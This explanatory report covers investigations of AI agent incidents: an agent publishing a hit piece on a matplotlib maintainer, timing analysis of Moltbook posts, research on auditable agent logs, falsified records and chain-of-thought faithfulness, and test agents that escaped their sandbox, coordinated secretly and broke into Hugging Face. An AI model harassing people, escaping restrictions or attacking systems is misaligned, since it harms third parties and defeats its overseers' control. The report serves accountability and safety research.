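Scott Shambaugh had to investigate an OpenClaw agent without access to its disk. He is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to the library (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh rejected it because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post about him. The post, which 404 Media quotes, accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and of deciding that AI agents weren't welcome.

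Nobody knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, describes what he could learn about it from the outside. He collected the account's public activity on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this period.

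The account's 59 hours of continuous activity are good evidence that software was running it, since one person could hardly have kept going that long. They are much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because an operator could have sent the instruction in a moment. A plot of activity by time of day was less helpful because the agent was often replying to other people. Shambaugh thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were online, so using it to guess the operator's time zone could easily have given the wrong answer.

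The agent's own statements were of little help. In one comment, it wrote that it had not been advised to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. But it also seemed to say that it had deployed itself and given itself that advice, so Shambaugh gave the comment little weight. Press reports were not entirely reliable either. Ars Technica withdrew an article about the case after admitting that it contained AI-generated quotations attributed to Shambaugh.

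Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary. To detect false claims, he asked the operator to send him a unique key privately, then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the sender controlled the account at that moment, but not that they had controlled it during the attack. He also asked for the history of the agent's `SOUL.md`, since the current version wouldn't show whether the operator or the agent had written the important lines.

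### What the operator's account changed

The Decoder reports that someone claiming to be the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. The operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, describes an agent with very little supervision. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work, and create its own scheduled jobs for checking messages and finding projects. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to answer them itself. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence in the statement says that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but a "not" is presumably missing.

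The operator also published the agent's `SOUL.md`, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file's instructions were to have strong opinions, push back against people who tried to intimidate it, champion free speech, and not be an asshole. The file had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training, and Shambaugh found it remarkable mainly for being so ordinary.

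Until then, Shambaugh had not been able to say whether the attack came from a direct order or from the agent's general instructions. With the statement and the file, he gave rough odds:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without an order | 75% | Long posts in quick succession, the combative instructions, the later apology, the operator's denial |
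| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | An anonymous source, a six-day delay, no logs beyond GitHub |
| A person wrote it or prompted a chatbot by hand, and there was no agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind, evidence of human involvement on Moltbook |

The first explanation does not specify whether the operator or the agent made the instructions combative. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read more like a model's writing. OpenClaw's default `SOUL.md` invites the agent to revise the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Shambaugh thought both had most likely contributed.

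Shambaugh's odds are a personal judgement by the target of the agent's attack, and they rely partly on the operator, who had a motive to play down their own role. The agent had published a copy of `SOUL.md` that matched except for the last few lines, which were missing, but this adds little because the operator could post to the same blog. Shambaugh's comparison of writing styles gives some independent support. The operator's post had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, as if someone had written it in a word processor, whereas the agent's posts had straight apostrophes and many typical features of AI-written text. This suggests that the posts had different writers, but a person could still have told the model to write the attack.

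An investigator could have answered most of these questions from the agent's files. The transcript would show whether the operator sent a message before the command that published the attack, and the job logs would show whether a timer had started the session. The files would also show any edits the agent made to `SOUL.md` with its file tools. But Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that, according to the agent's GitHub profile, the operator had deleted its virtual machine and server. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. Even if each provider kept records, an investigator would have to identify all the providers and combine their records.

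Without those records, the operator's name and the truth of the statement remained unverified. Shambaugh wrote that he had found clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

### Posting rhythms on Moltbook

Moltbook, which Shambaugh cited for his third explanation, is a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It drew worldwide attention when its agents appeared to debate their own consciousness, found a religion about crustaceans and declare humanity obsolete. But people could tell their agents what to post, or pose as agents themselves. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was unprotected, which let outsiders post as other people's agents until the site fixed it. The database showed about 1.5 million agents registered to about 17,000 human accounts.

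Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous posts from human-directed ones by their timing. Moltbook's instructions told OpenClaw agents to check the site on a timer, at least four hours apart. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person might tell it to post at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts:

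$$\text{CoV} = \frac{s}{\bar{x}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average gap and $s$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Posts exactly four hours apart give 0. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 15 hours also average four hours, but give about 1.8. Li left out comments because agents often write them in reply to others and not on a schedule. Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1.0 as human-influenced.

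Of 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had the five posts that the method requires. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the other 29.9% as in between. The 54.8% is a share of the more active accounts, not of activity, and it includes real agents that people sometimes prompted. Shambaugh inaccurately described it as 54% of Moltbook's activity coming from humans masquerading as bots. Li also traced six viral topics, including consciousness and the crustacean religion, to their first posts. None came from an account with a clearly regular posting pattern.

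### How far the timing evidence can be trusted

Li had no set of posts whose origin was known, so the method's error rate is unknown. An account's timing was not associated with the wording of its posts or the kind of person who owned it. The main check came by accident, when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach and every owner had to log their agent in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned had irregular timing, and concludes that people who directed their agents came back first. Elsewhere, Li explains a high share of regular accounts over the following days by saying that autonomous agents needed no new login and came back before their operators. These explanations contradict each other, and the shutdown is weak evidence for the method if either order of return counts as confirmation.

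The shutdown may also have distorted the measure. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second, but mentions no correction for the time offline. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for two days before the shutdown and two days after it. It has 24 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of about 1.4. Without a correction, Li's method would class this regular agent as human-influenced.

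Ordinary interruptions have a similar effect. *Autoreflection* treats very regular posting as strong evidence of automation, but notes that irregular posting has many causes besides a person. Another user may mention the agent and wake it early, its owner's laptop may be off, its budget for the model may run out, or it may check the site and decide not to post. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes. Each agent would have had 504 sessions in an uninterrupted week, but had about 400. Technical limits stopped some sessions, and the researchers had to restart them by hand, sometimes at a faster or slower rate.

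*Form Without Function* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about accounts with irregular timing. It examined 100 of Moltbook's most active accounts and found 99 of them irregular, but concluded that they were automated because the typical gap between their actions was under four minutes. The study counted comments as well as posts and used a lower threshold for irregularity, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with Li's. But it shows that irregular timing means little unless speed is also considered.

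The first viral post about consciousness may be an example of this. Li traces it to an irregular account on 28 January and describes it as a post about error correction in several fields. The account was probably Dominus, which wrote a post called "Error Correction is Everywhere", according to *Autoreflection*. That night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, too soon for anyone to have typed it. The gaps between its posts nevertheless suggest human direction, so a person could have suggested some of the posts while software handled the replies.

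Speed shows that a program submitted the text, but not who decided what it would say. Li found four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, about a third of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on a single day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script, so in this case machine-like speed was a sign of human control. The timing strongly suggests that someone coordinated the accounts, but it doesn't identify that person, and Li's comparison of the accounts' comments left open the possibility of several operators. Investigators did similar tracing on a larger scale that autumn, across many websites.

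People can also make directed posts look autonomous. Li argues that a steady four-hour rhythm is hard to fake because it takes sustained effort, but an operator can automate the posts with a scheduler, as Li partly concedes. The operator can also use the agent's own timer. An instruction in `HEARTBEAT.md` to promote a cryptocurrency would produce regular posts on a subject that a person had chosen. MJ Rathbun's activity was ambiguous in the same way, since its regular rhythm came at least partly from jobs that the operator had told it to create.

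A better test would use agents whose owners keep complete transcripts. Researchers could give some agents no instructions, direct others by hand and give a third group scheduled instructions, then see how often they can identify an agent's group from the timing alone.

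## Spring 2026: What a record must contain to support a verdict

Shambaugh could not find out whether anyone had ordered the attack on him, because the operator had deleted the agent's files. Even with the files, an investigator may be no better off if the software never recorded the detail that matters. In *Auditable Agents* (April 2026), Nian and colleagues set out what a record must contain for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict. They call a system auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to support such a verdict. Their central claim is that without this evidence, nobody can be held accountable for what an agent did.

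### Five conditions

Their example is a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, and then drafts and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. A full verdict on this email has five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action, $c$ is the context in which the agent took it, and $\nu$ is the finding that it complied with a stated rule or violated it. The chain of people and software responsible is $r$, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record from changes. Each part requires one condition to hold:

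| Condition | What the auditor needs to establish | How the email audit could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | The log lists a database query but not what it asked for or returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | The stages that led to the action | The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier draft |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | The log doesn't show which draft a person approved |
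| Responsibility attribution | Who requested, passed on and carried out the action | The log names the agent that sent the email but not the one that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | That nobody has changed the record | Staff can edit the log without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues also propose ways to measure these conditions, usually in pairs, because a log can cover a lot and still be nearly useless. One measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and another is the average share of necessary details recorded for those actions. A log that lists every action but keeps only one necessary detail in five scores 100% on the first measure and 20% on the second. Lifecycle coverage is harder to measure because, unless the software marks the start and end of each stage, an auditor can't distinguish a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Nian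 and colleagues leave it to each operator to decide what scores are good enough and give no guidance on how to decide.

### Undecidable from the record

When an auditor checks a rule against a record, there are three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the record. Suppose the company requires a person to approve the exact text of any email containing customer data before the agent sends it. The log reads:

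| Time | Event | By | Draft | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Read customer's name, address and balance | Agent | – | – |
| 14:02:31 | Block email | Policy check | 1 | Outside address |
| 14:03:05 | Approve email | Employee | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| 14:03:09 | Send email | Agent | 3 | Outside address |

The agent complied if the employee approved draft 3, but broke the rule if the employee approved draft 2 and the agent then changed it. The log would be identical in both cases, so any method of reading it would give the same answer for both. A verdict of compliance or violation would therefore be wrong in one of them, and the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

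If a rule depends on a field that is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, the record cannot establish whether the rule was followed. Software normally writes the same fields for every event of a given type, so the omission affects every email the agent has sent and every rule about what people approved, such as a rule that the approver must have seen the recipient's address. Logging more events with the same fields wouldn't help.

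Nian and colleagues' own proof is very short, because they define a rule as decidable only if the record contains every field the rule requires. The argument from two possible histories comes from Zhao's October 2026 follow-up, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, and gives a better reason to accept the proposition. It also shows that the proposition, read literally, is slightly too strong, because a record with a missing field can sometimes still prove a violation. If the employee had approved the email at 14:05, after it was sent, the agent would have broken the rule whichever draft the employee approved.

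Zhao uses this asymmetry to judge claims about many actions, such as "a person approved every external email in March". One proven exception refutes the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that no email is missing from the records. In Zhao's invented case, a company loses an hour of its authorisation server's log while moving data, and no record of approval survives for an email sent in that hour. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, since someone may have approved the email. Zhao advises calling the email undecidable, naming the record that would have settled the matter, and reporting the lost log as a separate failing. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events but, as Zhao points out, doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

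The proposition applies only to rules that a program can check. Applying a rule against emails that disclose anything that could identify a customer takes judgement, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules to future research. The gap is awkward because the recipient's complaint in their own example may well be about such a rule.

### Hash chains and signatures

A record with every necessary field is still weak evidence if someone could have edited it. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels:

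- Level 0: people with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- Level 2: the entries form a hash chain, so that changing one of them invalidates the links after it.
- Level 3: entries or batches carry digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the original system.

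A hash is a short code computed from some data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, the hash of each log entry covers the previous entry's hash, the entry's position and its content. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A toy function that anyone could defeat is enough to show the principle:

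$$h_i = (7h_{i-1} + 13i + 31x_i) \bmod 1000$$

Here $h_i$ is the hash of entry $i$, $x_i$ is a number representing its content, and $h_0$ is 0. The last part of the formula means keeping only the final three digits. Suppose an agent reads 12 customer records, an employee approves sending 2 of them, and the agent sends all 12. Someone later tries to hide the problem by changing the 2 to 12.

| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Correct hash after the change |
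|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads 12 | 0 + 13 + 372 = 385 | 385 | 385 |
| 2. Employee approves 2 | 2,695 + 26 + 62 = 2,783 | 783 | 093 |
| 3. Agent sends 12 | 5,481 + 39 + 372 = 5,892 | 892 | 062 |

After the change, entry 2 should have the hash 093, but the log still has 783. If the culprit corrects that too, entry 3 no longer fits, because its hash depends on the old 783, so every later hash has to be recalculated. Anyone who controls the whole log can do this easily, and the result is a consistent chain ending in 062. Only someone who had kept the original final hash, 892, elsewhere would notice. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a similar log for AI agents that design genetic sequences, points out that cutting entries off the end also leaves a valid chain. To detect this, an auditor needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

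A signer creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the data and that the data has not changed since. But if the operator holds the key, the operator can rewrite the log and sign the new version. Operators can limit this risk by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service or publishing it on a blockchain. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), this can prove that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time. As Nian and colleagues note, signing an old log today does not show whether it was changed before it was signed.

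The four levels are therefore an incomplete guide to how strong a record is as evidence. A hash chain can be better evidence than a signed log if an outsider holds the chain's latest hash and only the operator holds the log's signing key.

### Entries that were false from the start

Neither a hash chain nor a signature shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. For *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent. They then altered aider's scaffolding so that in 14 runs it left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

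Software can also leave things out of a record by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the scaffolding rejected the reply and requested a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this or a similar problem left 19 records missing tool calls that the model had made, with no sign of a gap.

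Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues made one careful alteration in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a human panel which records looked altered. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. The human panel, judging by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records. Altered transcripts also turned up outside the laboratory, in the Hugging Face investigation that summer.

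Dai and colleagues had much more success with a second record, kept outside the scaffolding. It logged every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. Anything in this record but missing from the agent's own was an omission, and anything only the agent's record contained was an invention or a change. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Someone who controls both records could still falsify both, but in that test the model provider also had copies of all 708 model calls, and they matched. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building or running agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

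For some actions, a second record already exists. In Zhao's invented case, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log didn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor needs another record to determine which of these happened.

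### What the 617 findings and 8.3 milliseconds measure

Nian and colleagues support their argument with measurements from three tools they developed themselves. One of these, a scanner described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model.

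These findings are possible weaknesses in code and don't show whether a project keeps complete records. A project with many of them could still log everything. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the findings are only a proxy, but argue that systems without basic security are unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. This is plausible, though they did not test it by examining the six projects' logs.

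The count is also uncertain. On its makers' benchmark, the scanner found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised six false alarms. But when Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 as likely false alarms. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that the scanner found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a tool for building agents, and notes that suspicious code may never cause a problem in a real run. Dai and colleagues' survey of 16 frameworks is more direct evidence about auditability, although it relied on language models to read the code.

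Aegis is a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls. It checks each call against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

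This is good evidence that one recording layer can be fast. It doesn't show that an auditor could reach a correct verdict from the entries. Aegis records which agent made a call but not the whole chain of delegation behind it. Recording alone may take much less time. *Agent Flight Recorder*, by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), describes a hash-chained recorder that added a median of 48 microseconds per event, though on different workloads. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited one system against all five conditions.

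### Recording the agent's reasons

An agent's record could satisfy all five conditions without showing why the agent acted. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose storing the reasons too. They work at Oracle, where they have tried the idea on an agent that investigates technical failures. In their Agent Execution Record, the agent fills in fields for its intent, observation and inference at each step.

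In the paper's example, the agent is investigating failed connections to a database. At one step, its intent is to find the failing server by checking each server's listener, the program that accepts connections. A tool reports that the third server has no listener. The agent's observation is that this explains the failed connections, and its inference is that it still needs to find out why the listener stopped. It writes a new version of its plan, linked to this step, and eventually concludes that the server ran out of memory. The record also lists the explanations the agent rejected and the steps that ruled them out.

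Vispute and Kadam argue that the agent has to record its reasons at the time, because nobody can reliably work them out later from its actions. Two runs might make the same tool call to check the listeners, one as part of a routine sequence and the other because of a code in an error message. This is a good reason to ask the agent, but also to be careful with its answer, because an auditor can't use actions that fit both reasons to check which one was real.

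Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent may rationalise afterwards or write something that sounds plausible but means little. To check the rest of the record, separate software logs the agent's tool calls, commands and file changes, and scores how well they match the agent's account. This would expose an agent that reported searching one region but searched another. The software can't check the three fields. Vispute and Kadam describe how they plan to evaluate the system but have not yet reported full results.

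Bindschaedler and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their recorder stores the action the model proposed and omits its chain of thought, because reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Whether a chain of thought is worth storing depends partly on how often it mentions what influenced the model. Researchers often test this by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint towards a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they assume the hint influenced it and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

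Young tested 12 models with openly available weights, including DeepSeek-R1, and found that they acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate varied widely with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% overall for hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an auditor who keeps only the answers loses most of the acknowledgements. The percentages are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

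These rates determine how much an auditor can infer when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a possible influence. Suppose an auditor suspects that an old memory note influenced the customer email, but the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the note. Assume, for illustration, that the model mentions notes that had no influence 5% of the time. If it mentions influential notes 40% of the time, the probability of no mention is 95% without influence and 60% with it, so the omission favours no influence by only about 1.6 to 1. If it mentions influential notes 90% of the time, the ratio is 9.5 to 1. At the 40% rate, a mention is stronger evidence than an omission, favouring influence by 8 to 1.

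An auditor will rarely know the right rate to use. Young's tests used exam questions, and models may behave differently in long tasks with tools. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests for whether its models' reasoning is faithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also reports evidence that some models settle on an answer early but continue writing reasoning.

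A model's explanations can be informative without being complete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped a second model predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows why usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests. In one experiment, a monitor could tell which answers a hint had changed, although seven analyses of the models' internal workings failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

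It therefore makes sense to keep the chain of thought where possible, but to label it as the model's own account. If the chain of thought cites the memory note as the cause, the auditor can test that by counterfactual replay.

### Recovering authorship without logs

Sometimes the only evidence left is the text the agents produced, for instance when someone pasted it into a report and the logs are gone. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to identify which agent wrote which part. Their method, implicit execution tracing, is a form of watermarking that hides a statistical mark in each agent's choice of words.

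Every agent has its own secret key. Before the agent chooses a token, software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the key and the preceding text. The software then slightly raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, in a pattern that also comes from the key. The text reads normally, and these adjustments made no clear difference to accuracy on two sets of arithmetic problems.

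An auditor with all the keys can repeat the shuffle for each token in the finished text. Let $x_j(a)$ be the value that agent $a$'s pattern assigns to the token at position $j$. This is positive if the pattern would have favoured that token and negative if it would have discouraged it. The auditor averages the values over a window of $w$ tokens, usually 64:

$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

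The average should be clearly positive for the agent that wrote the passage and close to zero for the others. The auditor places a boundary between two authors where the agent with the highest average changes.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8–86.7% of tokens to the right agent without names or logs. The best method that didn't use marks got 73–77% right, and two language models guessing from unmarked text got less than a third right.

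Finding the agent responsible for a failure is harder. Nian, Cao and colleagues tested this on Who&When, the benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, with a small model reading the logs. The table shows how often it named the right agent:

| Way of reading the log | With agents' names | Names removed | Names removed, authors recovered from marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
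| Step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

A model can hardly name the right agent in a log without names, so the large improvement over such logs is unsurprising. Random guessing among the agents, which the auditor could do from the list of keys, is a fairer baseline. Guessing is right 29.1% of the time on Who&When's short logs, which the experiment mainly used. The marks are good at showing who wrote a passage, but this experiment therefore gives no reason to think that they help find who caused a failure.

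The marks survive some editing. Translating the text into French and back lowered token accuracy by less than 2.4 points, while translating it through Chinese lowered it by over 5. Heavier rewriting weakens the marks further, and the method isn't designed to withstand someone who deliberately removes or forges them.

The main limitation is that someone has to set all this up in advance. The agents' software must add the marks as the model writes, and a trusted auditor must have a register of the keys. An operator who rents a model through an API would usually need the provider's help, because the software has to change the model's token scores. Nothing suggests that MJ Rathbun's posts carried such marks. If they had, Shambaugh might have been able to confirm that the agent wrote the attack, but not whether its operator had told it to.

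## July and August 2026: Investigating the agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Shambaugh had learned little about the agent that attacked him because its operator deleted the files. This time a huge number of records survived, but they were split between two companies, and for several days neither company knew that both sets of records concerned the same event.

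The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Many got round these restrictions, and about 1,200 communicated through an improvised, unauthorised message board inside a service for installing software packages. About 700 took part in the attack, which reached some of Hugging Face's production systems, private data and source code between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards switched off for the test.

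### Joining the two companies' records

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company could tell from the pattern of activity that its attacker was a system of AI agents, but not which model they used or who was running them. It first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the sequence of events in hours.

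OpenAI found the connection four days later. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | – | Discloses an intrusion by unidentified agents |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its own data | – |
| 19 July | Investigates an alert about its research systems and traces it to ExploitGym, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face | – |
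| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that its agents had used, and contacts Hugging Face | Replies that it has already replaced two of them, and that the same storage account and an OpenAI server name appear in its own investigation |
| 21 July | Discloses its agents' involvement | – |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights the moment when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The matching credentials suggested a single incident, but two attackers can hold the same stolen password, and OpenAI wrote only that the match made a single incident "possible". The storage account and the server name were much more specific evidence.

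Hugging Face later obtained some of the agents' own logs, which they had left on an outside computer they used as a base. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation of how it matched these logs with its own platform's logs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) presents the resulting timeline of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes a smaller, third-party collection of 544 files and other objects, which threat-monitoring software had catalogued from two public repositories where the agents stored material. This collection covers under nine hours of the attack.

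These records show in detail what the agents did to Hugging Face, but contain little about why, because OpenAI held the agents' instructions, their reasoning and most of their messages to each other.

### The terms of the outside investigation

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine that material. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they found. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The agreement limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions:

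1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions METR had proposed in a 28 July post about how outsiders could investigate a model's tendencies after an incident. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The list omits three topics from METR's post: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

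The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the data. They could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves.

One of their two main sources was a copy of the part of the package service that held the board. About 1.2 million of its entries began with the two letters that agents used to mark messages. Most of these were pieces of files, which agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of parts because entries had a length limit. Software grouped entries with similar names and consecutive numbers, joined them, and checked whether the result was a valid file. This identified 1,048,169 entries as pieces of 5,855 files. About a quarter of the files were incomplete or damaged. Adding some 63,000 ordinary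 messages and a few thousand items that the software probably missed brings the total to over 70,000 messages and files.

The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought.

### Matching messages to writers and readers

Any agent could post on the board under any name, so the name on a message was weak evidence of who had written it. One agent posted as another by mistake and triggered an action it had not intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages with secret keys, but only 19 had published a key by the end of 13 July, and their 429 signed messages were less than 1% of the total. For unsigned messages, the best evidence of authorship was the tool call in an agent's transcript that had posted the message.

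To trace a single message, Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent search all the transcripts for its tool call and told it to try other approaches if the first search failed. This was too slow to do for every message on the board, so for a broader view they had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the transcripts one context window at a time and pick out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. A message counted as read only if the agent had responded to it in some significant way. Software then paired each message's writer with its readers.

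One agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, posted hundreds of assignments. That count measures how much work it tried to hand out, but not how much other agents took on, since an instruction has no effect if nobody reads it. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that led back to PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

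The paired database has its own faults. It contains about 110,000 messages, more than the board did, probably because it includes many that agents tried and failed to post. It also can't be used to find missing transcripts, as tracing from the board can, because every message in it comes from a transcript.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not recover these in the time available. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for places where an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. If entries $a$ and $b$ in a transcript have known times $t_a$ and $t_b$, the estimated time of an entry $k$ between them is

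$$\hat{t}_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Suppose entry 400 shows 14:00 and entry 460 shows 14:12. Entry 430 is halfway between them, so the estimate is 14:06. The formula assumes every entry took equally long. If the agent spent the first nine minutes waiting for one program to finish, and the other entries followed at a steady pace, the true time would be about 14:10.

To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from the others around it, and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur in clusters and the test needed a known time on each side of the hidden one. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that the investigators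 had read directly from transcripts were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes.

In OpenAI's own timeline, a Hugging Face server first disclosed data at 04:38 on 11 July, and agents first ran a command on one at 16:07. Wijk and colleagues had put these events at about 04:40 and 16:00. They had not seen OpenAI's report, but they relied on earlier timelines from both companies for some technical details, so the agreement isn't fully independent. In both reports, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, but Wijk and colleagues count two credentials and OpenAI counts 14.

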